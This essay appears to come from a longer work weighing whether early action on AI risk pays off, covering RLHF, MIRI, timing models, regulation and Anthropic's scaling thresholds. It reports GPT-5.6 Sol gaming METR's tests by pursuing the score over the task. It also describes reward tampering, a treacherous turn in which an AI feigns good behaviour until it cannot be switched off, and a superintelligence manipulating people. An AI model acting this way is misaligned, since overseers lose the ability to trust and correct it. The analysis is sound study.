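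The growth of AI governance, the study of how societies should manage AI, supports Ord's advice. When Allan Dafoe described the field to him about ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and many governments want their help. Governments could not have found so many trained people in 2026 if nobody had entered the field until the need was obvious.

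### Alexander's argument for starting in 2015

Alexander disagreed with his readers about Turing. He set out the case for working on AI risk in five steps.

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually build human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue to AI far above the human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so powerful that human survival depends on whether its goals are compatible with ours.
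4. People can already do research that improves the chances of getting those goals right.
5. They should therefore start now, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

Alexander was more than 95 percent confident in each of the first three steps but only about 50 percent confident in each of the last two. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five are true is at least 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 21 percent. So he was quite unsure whether early research would help, which is the subject of the third premise. But he thought it would be strange to accept the first three steps and not even investigate. He pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as the world had ever spent on AI risk.

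Alexander thought that some problems affect very broad classes of minds, so researchers could study them without knowing how anyone would build an AGI. This was a more modest aim than the one his readers imagined, which was to write an artificial conscience in 2015 for a machine built in 2075. He would have been extremely surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal mathematics to make decisions, and he gave three examples of problems that systems using either one might have.

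The first was wireheading. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate those parts, neglecting everything else. An AI that gets its reward as a number might likewise learn to change the number instead of doing its job. Another problem, drawn from Pascal's wager, was that anyone could manipulate a machine that multiplies probabilities by payoffs if they promised it a large enough payoff. He also worried that a machine might follow instructions too literally. For example, an AI told to end world hunger might kill everyone who is hungry.

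Alexander also explained why later researchers might not be able to deal with these problems in time, even though they would know much more about AI. An AI's behavior might change only once it became very capable. For an AI trying to cure cancer, the best approach may be to develop drugs that people approve of while they can still switch it off. Once they can't switch it off, it no longer needs their approval. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Alexander compared it to the brain's weakness to heroin, which rats share with people. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to remove this weakness, but the weakness did no harm until an animal was intelligent enough to make the drug.

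His other main reason was that takeoff might be fast. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or months, researchers would have almost no time to learn from the first human-level systems. Some problems also take a long time to solve even without such surprises. For example, philosophers had been discussing Pascal's wager for about 350 years without finding a general solution.

### What became of Alexander's examples

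Wireheading has turned out to be the most relevant of Alexander's three problems. Companies train their models with reinforcement learning, and the models learn to pursue the score instead of the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's tests. Alexander's example involved a system changing its own reward, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not do, but the underlying fault is much the same.

However, Alexander expected this problem to appear suddenly in superintelligent machines, and thought even human-level AI might be unable to tamper with its reward. A related form has already appeared in models that still can't do many ordinary jobs. Researchers can therefore study it in systems they can switch off, which weakens the argument for having studied it in 2015. This early appearance doesn't rule out a treacherous turn, because a system that behaved well only until it became powerful would give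 no such warning.

Overly literal readings of instructions have caused less trouble than Alexander feared. He thought that programmers would have to build in the desire to do what people mean from the ground up. Language models instead learn from human writing what people usually mean, and a chatbot asked how to end world hunger will discuss farming and aid. Training has produced much of this behavior without anyone writing down a formal theory of ethics, although good behavior in a conversation doesn't prove that a model has the right goals. The problem of enormous payoffs has hardly mattered so far, since language models don't choose their words by multiplying probabilities by payoffs.

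Researchers have also had several years to study systems that are useful but far from superintelligent. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, thinks this vindicates Paul Christiano, who predicted a much slower takeoff than Eliezer Yudkowsky did. But nobody has yet seen AI go from human level to superintelligence, and METR's report on Anthropic suggests that progress has recently sped up.

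### Learning from human preferences

The best example of useful early safety research is a method that Christiano first wrote about in 2015. It lets people train an AI by judging what it does, so they don't have to define good behavior in advance.

1. The AI makes two attempts at a task, and a person chooses the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each attempt a score.
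3. The AI practices by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward.

The reward model learns by treating the chance that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 50 percent. If A scores two points more, it is about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these chances better fit the person's actual choices. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be very hard to define in code.

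In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. In 2019, his colleagues at OpenAI finished their first project applying the method to language models. The company then used it to train InstructGPT, a model designed to follow instructions, and ChatGPT. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

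Christiano began before Google's researchers introduced the transformer, so he could not have known what kind of system would use his method. The method was useful anyway, which is a clear counterexample to the story about Turing and the punch cards. It is less clear how much starting early helped. Christiano thinks somebody would have developed the method sooner or later, and Ord had listed this as a way for early work to lose its value.

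People also disagree about whether the method has made the world safer. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka argued that the method was largely responsible for ChatGPT's success, and that the resulting race between companies advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that OpenAI could have achieved a similar effect by training the model on examples of good conversations. He guesses that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Ngo finds Habryka more convincing.

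The method also doesn't solve the whole problem, because people can reward only what looks good to them. Christiano always regarded it as a first stage. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AIs debate while a person judges, also need an AI that learns from expensive human judgments, so researchers had to make that work first. Ord called this kind of sequence serial depth.

But Christiano also expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers have systems that are much closer to being dangerous, because only then can they study such things as realistic forms of deception. Although he helped invent the most successful early method, he agrees with Ord that most of the specific research is better left until later.

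### Formal theories of ideal agents

MIRI took nearly the opposite approach and tried to understand ideal reasoning before anyone had built a machine that reasoned well. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that foundational research already possible at the time would make later systems easier to align. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes this as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

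One of its questions was how two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate. If each cooperates only when it can prove that the other will, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both will find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a paper by Andrew Critch that extends the theorem to programs with limited resources.

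These results have had little use in today's AI, because companies train neural networks and nobody writes down the rules by which the networks reason. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened?*, someone who contributed a main result on cooperation says the field has little connection to the AIs people are now developing. The commenter calls it an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy but is wary of overselling it.

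MIRI has also admitted a failure, but of a different program. In late 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that a research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI said it continued to support its formal work on a smaller scale.

Defenders of the formal work have made two main arguments. One is that a precise theory of intelligence would let people build an AI they fully understood. This now looks unlikely to happen in time, since companies are getting close to AGI without such a theory. The other is that clearer ideas about reasoning and goals would help people find and fix faults in any AI, however it was built. Ngo holds a version of this second view and hopes that a better understanding of intelligence could help align neural networks that people built without that understanding.

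One critic thinks intelligence is too complicated for a simple theory. Ngo answers that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin and computation before Turing. He says it is hard for people working on a subject to tell whether it is really messy or just not yet understood. Another defender adds that only a few people have ever tried to find such a theory, compared with the vast effort that has gone into neural networks.

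Ngo's examples are all successes, and he accepts that some fields have stayed messy. His examples show that a simple theory of intelligence could exist, but not that researchers will find it soon. If researchers need such a theory, they have a good reason to start early, because deep theories usually depend on a long series of earlier ideas. Yudkowsky has said that too little time remains for this research to have much effect. If he is right, the mistake was to start too late or with too few people.

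Two research programs are too few to show how often early work succeeds. One difference is that Christiano's group could test its method at each stage, first on simulated robots and then on small language models, whereas MIRI had no system to test its theories on. Safety researchers in 2026 are much better placed than either group was, because they can experiment on models that may be direct predecessors of AGI. Ord's estimate of less than a tenth is therefore probably too low for research on today's models, unless Yann LeCun is right that AGI will need a different kind of system.

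### The cost of waiting seven years

On Ord's 2026 estimates, a long project is more likely to have its effect before transformative AI arrives if it starts now than if it starts later. His example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book begun now has an 80 percent chance of having its effect in time. One begun seven years from now would finish around 2038, his median date for transformative AI, so its chance would be about 50 percent.

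If N is the value of the project begun now and L is the value of the later one, each supposing that it finishes in time, waiting pays only when

0.5 × L > 0.8 × N, or L > 1.6 × N

The later project has to be at least 1.6 times as valuable to make up for the risk of arriving too late. For a two-year delay, the figure is only about 1.1, if the probability rises evenly between 2031 and 2038.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the work. Work on a technique that relies on the details of a future AI's design might be ten times as valuable in seven years, when researchers know more about that design. If so, it should wait. Training students to do safety research is unlikely to become much more valuable if it is delayed, and students who qualify sooner can start training others sooner.

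Waiting is less risky if AGI is further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, which would give the later project about an 80 percent chance of finishing in time. Even if the project begun now were certain to finish, the later one would need to be only 1.25 times as valuable to match it in expected value. The third premise is therefore partly right. If AGI is probably decades away, people lose little by postponing research that better information would greatly improve, but they can still lose a lot by postponing work whose benefits grow over time.

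The calculation leaves out several things that favor an early start. Researchers cannot save their labor as they can save money, so someone who does nothing for seven years loses seven years of work. Projects also tend to overrun. Christiano says two of his schedules at OpenAI were about 2.5 times too optimistic. If a five-year project started now overran by the same factor, it would finish in 2039, and its chance of finishing in time would be slightly below 50 percent. Ord adds that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so each person can make more difference now.

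He guesses that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first. In the other cases, the person should choose something quicker.

### Leaving the problem to future AI

A newer argument for waiting is that AI will do the work itself. People could spend years on a problem that a much more capable system would later solve in a day. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses this argument at length. An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI that does research. In the version the paper discusses, alignment is the only problem people need to work on now, because superintelligence will either be misaligned and take over or be aligned and solve our other problems.

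They accept part of this. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, for instance, people who search for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until it does. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late in the explosion. But they argue that some problems can't wait until then.

Some dangers may arrive before the AI that could help with them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. If the group succeeded, it would also control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use that system to restore the balance of power.

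Some opportunities will also disappear. The United States and China might agree today that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits, since a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one country had built it, that country would have no reason to sign. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord calls for an immediate ban on AI whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, people cannot monitor. This may be another example, because the ban would probably be harder to introduce once companies depended on such AI.

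Other preparations take time because they depend on people. Officials who handle sensitive information often can't use the best AI models, and governments need time to change their purchasing rules and train their staff. If governments wait until they urgently need an AI's advice, they may not be able to get it or know whether to trust it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are mostly concerned with problems other than alignment. A superintelligence could help with those problems only if its makers had already aligned it. Some researchers hope to leave much of alignment to AI as well. They expect that a model people trust could help align and monitor a slightly more capable one, which could then do the same for its successor. Under this plan, people would never have to align a superintelligence in a single step.

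But people have to trust each model or be able to check its work. Small risks also add up over many steps. If each new model had a 95 percent chance of being as well aligned as the last, ten steps in a row would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Better checks could improve those odds, but people would have to develop them in advance.

AI can already help with some safety research, such as running experiments and finding bugs. It is much worse at deciding what to study, as METR found when it asked models to design tests. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo thinks scientific progress comes from developing new concepts. If alignment needs new concepts, AI may not be able to do the most important part of the research until shortly before it becomes dangerous.

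Some researchers think that little of this research is still necessary. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current methods will be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. If they are right, postponing such research does less harm, whenever AGI arrives. But a 5 percent chance of extinction is still enormous, and Transformer says some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

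People who plan to rely on AI for safety research still have preparation to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data and writing down well-defined questions, so that AI can start useful work as soon as it is able to. They think gaining even a few months this way could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

### How long laws and institutions take

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, applies the point about lead time to government. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he wrote that nobody knows when AGI will emerge, while laws, regulators and treaties take "many years, if not decades" to put in place.

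Past cases support him. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Thirteen years later, in 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict them. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements due to apply later. Ord's forecast implies that a treaty on advanced AI completed thirteen years from now would have slightly less than an even chance of being ready in time.

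More capable AI might draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still have to negotiate it and legislatures approve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the events of the past century happening in ten years. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

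A government can set up a regulator, hire and train inspectors, and give them the power to examine AI companies without knowing what kind of system will eventually become dangerous. Training the inspectors takes years, and they would be useful whether AGI came from language models or from something nobody has invented yet. Legislators can't foresee future AI any better than researchers can, and detailed rules written now for the AI of 2040 could look as odd as Turing's advice about punch cards. The regulator can set technical limits later, when its staff have seen the systems.

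## The costs of acting too early

If AGI turns out to be far off, a regulator that hires and trains inspectors does little harm, but one that keeps useful products off the market to prevent a disaster that was never coming does much more. Many people who would rather wait have the second case in mind. The third premise is only that waiting does little harm, and they add that acting early could do a lot.

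### What different measures cost

Safety research, tests of what models can do, and rules that require companies to report accidents are cheap, and a government can drop them if they prove useless. Slowing or stopping AI development could cost trillions of dollars and delay medical treatments. Some commitments take effect only when a specified condition is met, so they cost almost nothing until then but may cost a great deal afterward. For example, a company might promise to stop training larger models once one of them can help make a biological weapon.

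The more a measure costs, the more likely a disaster must be to justify it. Suppose a disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year, and each measure has a one in ten chance of preventing it. If a disaster were coming, each measure would save $10 trillion on average. A reporting rule that costs $100 million is therefore worth having if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100,000, while a slowdown that costs $1 trillion is worth having only if the chance is above 10 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent should support the reporting rule and oppose the slowdown. If the disaster would kill everyone, both thresholds are far lower, but the threshold for the slowdown is still 10,000 times as high as the one for the reporting rule.

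The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion without using probabilities. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call a government's action extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be.

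In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because of the burden it would have placed on companies. A year later he signed a lighter law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Distraction from present harms

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026) replied in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is a "highly convenient way" to avoid addressing the harms AI already causes. She found the timing suspicious because public opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing.

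In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyzed the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each supposed effect, they asked whether it was real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

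Uuk and his co-authors found little support for the argument that concern about extinction distracts from AI's current harms. Around the time of his 2024 veto, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose, and organizations working on AI ethics continued to attract funding. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but anyone can check the laws. The co-authors accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

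In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how headlines about AI affect public opinion, in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophes, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence that people can worry about both, but weaker evidence that legislatures can address both, because they have a limited number of days to pass laws.

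Research effort had not shifted far toward extinction risk by 2025 either. The AI Futures Project estimated that papers on subjects such as bias and fairness outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft alone had more than 400 people working on responsible AI, compared with perhaps 125 researchers working on extreme risks across all companies. The figure of 125 is a rough projection from 2022 by a group that wants more work on extreme risks, but the true number would have to be more than three times as high to reverse the comparison.

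None of this refutes Lennard's suspicion that an executive might bring up extinction to avoid talking about data centers. But it is a reason to judge executives' proposals by their likely effects. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents, for example, helps with both present and future harms.

### When a predicted date passes

People who warn of a disaster that doesn't happen may be ignored the next time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists this among the ways calls for a pause could backfire. He adds that if governments pause AI too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another one when it would help.

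Tornado warnings show that false alarms can do this kind of damage. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. But people in those places had years of experience with warnings, and nobody has comparable experience with AGI.

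How people word a warning probably affects how much credibility they lose if what they warned of doesn't happen. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements soon ruled out an impact. Because they had given a probability and explained that new measurements would change it, the astronomers could withdraw the warning without admitting a mistake.

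The scenario *AI 2027* is more exposed because it has a year in its title. Its authors' median estimates were later than 2027 when they published it, but many people know only the title. If 2028 begins without superintelligence, critics will say that the prediction failed, and it will be hard to explain that the authors had always thought this fairly likely. A law will also look foolish in 2028 if its supporters justified it by saying that AGI would arrive in 2027 and AGI hasn't arrived. A law that applies to any model able to help build a weapon avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the date.

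### Whether warnings attract investment

Another objection is that warnings help the companies they are about. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning that it advertises its products by suggesting they are dangerously good.

Recent evidence for this is weak. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, while talk of extinction was also increasing, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both. Share prices don't settle the matter either, because too many other things affect them. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30, the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training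 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The early history of the companies is better evidence. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AGI, had got many people interested in building it, had helped DeepMind find funding, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a good position to know. Warnings could have this effect when few investors had heard of AGI. They probably add much less interest now that companies plan to spend trillions of dollars on AI. The objection also applies more to publicity than to safety measures, since a rule about reporting accidents does little to attract people to AGI.

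### The people who would die during a delay

If superintelligence would save lives, delaying it would lead to deaths it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. A heart patient who waits for a more skillful surgeon might die of the disease first.

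Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

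which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

In a second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting also has a cost, because one person in forty dies each year in the meantime. The number of years to wait that gives the longest average life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m is the present yearly death rate (0.025) and n is the death rate after a success (about 0.0007). Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. If the risk today is 5 percent, the formula gives no wait at all. If it is 20 percent, the best wait is about eight months, and if it is 50 percent, a little over nine years. Whenever waiting pays, the model's advice is to stop once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. After that, another year of ordinary deaths costs more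 than another year of research saves.

Few people would accept a 19 percent chance of extinction. It is acceptable in the model mainly because the calculation includes only people who are already alive. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, for someone who also counts future generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving those generations out. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also argues that the model ignores what living people want. He thinks most of them would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

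In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth. He thought it was useful to work out the implications of one part of ethics at a time. That is a fair defense of the paper, but it means the 97 percent figure is not a recommendation.

The model also assumes that people need superintelligence to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that waiting far longer could be best if other research, perhaps with less powerful AI, produced effective treatments for aging.

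In his more detailed models, a pause works best near the end of development. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a real AGI to study, so a pause of months or a few years at that point would achieve more than the same pause today. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a reason not to slow AI development now, but also a reason to prepare early. A company can pause at the right moment only if it has good safety tests by then and, as Bostrom points out, leaders willing to act on the results.

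### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose early restrictions because they expect AI to change society slowly enough for people to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, and then organizations have to change how they work.

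Caution slows the last step, often for good reason. One tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. People can also start using a technology long before it changes their work much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all working hours.

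*AI as Normal Technology* mainly recommends resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. For example, governments can pay experts to find security flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids use, and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. In slides for a talk, Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, summarized the advice to governments as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

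They think trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would fail, because competitors catch up within months. They also think it would concentrate power in a few companies. Their 2026 essay gives the example of encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

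The case for resilience holds however fast AI advances, because secure hospitals are useful in any future. But resilience might not be enough if people lost control of a very capable system.

In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most cautious users. In one study, 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy software. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so people could still be using it for only a small share of their working hours.

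The stronger part of the reply is that the most important users are AI companies, which can use a new model for AI research the day it is ready, without needing approval from a body like a hospital committee. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed supports this. Slow adoption doesn't protect people from criminals either, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its habits.

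The two sides also disagree about preparing for dangers that are not yet close. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but people still control it, and they see no need to plan beyond that. They say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but not about electricity or computers. If their scenario comes true, they expect people to be better able to prepare for whatever follows.

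They give no date for what follows, but the AI Futures Project guesses from the comparison that they mean 50 to 100 years. It argues that some preparation would be worthwhile even then. People today wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less, and used antibiotics more sparingly. The group accepts that distant dangers deserve less weight because they are harder to foresee and prevent, but thinks they still deserve some.

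Hindsight makes these examples look better than they should, because people rarely remember the problems that somebody prepared for in vain. Still, antibiotics are a good example of when early action makes sense. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that bacteria could become resistant to it. Doctors already knew how to reduce the danger, and prescribing antibiotics only when patients needed them would have required little sacrifice.

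The two groups mostly agree on measures that require little sacrifice. Both want companies to be more open about their models and to report incidents, and both want legal protection for whistleblowers and more international cooperation. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". Most of the remaining disagreement is about what to do when reducing extinction risk would require large sacrifices or make other risks worse.

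### Waiting for a sign: Anthropic's threshold

A commitment that takes effect only when a warning sign appears should suit both sides. People who think AGI is far off expect it to require nothing of them, and people who think AGI is near expect it to protect them when they need it. Anthropic has tried this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risks.

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. An executive said it made little sense for Anthropic alone to keep such a promise while competitors rushed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor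 had already released one at least as capable, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold in its current policy for AI that speeds up AI research. The first is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, which the company says is not close. The second is to observe or expect a doubling in the speed of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

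In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking it had not.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to tell investors about the risks. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 9 it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it declared the threshold met, on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

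Anthropic relied on expectations partly because measurements of progress arrive late. A model's test scores reflect research that people finished months earlier. If progress doubles in speed and it takes six months of results to confirm this, a year's worth of progress at the old speed will have happened by then. METR had recommended in an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that Anthropic publish evidence that would reveal changes sooner.

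Such delays could use up the best chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues argue that these chances come before anyone builds a superintelligence, because it might manipulate people or find its own resources. They are answering people who think delay doesn't matter because the danger will be obvious. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. The earlier chances are also easy to miss. Anthropic admitted that it recognized an acceleration only in retrospect, even though it could see all its own data. A government that waits for published proof of rapid progress would learn of it even later.

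One weakness of acting on expectations is that outsiders can't check them. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also removed forecasts for future models from METR's public report. A company could therefore declare a threshold met early to look responsible, or late to avoid the consequences, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

The consequences in this case are modest. Anthropic's policy includes plans to keep records of critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behavior by employees and by other AI systems, and improve security. The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Less than nine months before it declared this threshold met, the company had removed its promise to stop training.

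On November 30 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no security incident led to the delay, and that six weeks is substantial when American competitors are only a few months apart.

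This choice was voluntary, and Anthropic or a less cautious company could choose differently next time. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would apply to competitors too, which would remove Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise.

### A delay until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* reports. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would then develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. They would publish everything except the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors,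 thinks it is worth recommending the right policy even to governments that probably won't listen.

Bostrom's assumptions give a rough estimate of how many people could die because of the delay. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028 and end nearly all deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 745 million people, or 9 percent of the world's population, would die during a twelve-year delay. If we count only people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by roughly nine percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a large reduction, but someone who puts the risk at 30 percent and thinks a decade of research could halve it would support the delay. Someone who also counts future generations would support it for a much smaller reduction.

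If superintelligence would not have arrived before 2040 anyway, few of those lives would be lost because of the delay. But the delay would also achieve little, and governments would still have to pay for inspections and might hold back useful AI that was never dangerous. Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI by 2038 at 50 percent, so his estimates imply a substantial chance that the slowdown would be unnecessary.

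Limits on AI would be difficult to enforce. Kapoor and Narayanan note that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bomb makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no equivalent to uranium. Advanced chips are a partial exception, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. Bostrom adds that a pause could push research into secret military programs, or become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could also advance very suddenly when the pause ended.

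The proposal is less extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's standards than it first appears. It would restrict companies before any catastrophe had happened, but if the danger is losing control of superintelligence, the restrictions would fall mainly on the companies that would cause the harm. Governments could also adopt a treaty through their normal procedures, without emergency powers.

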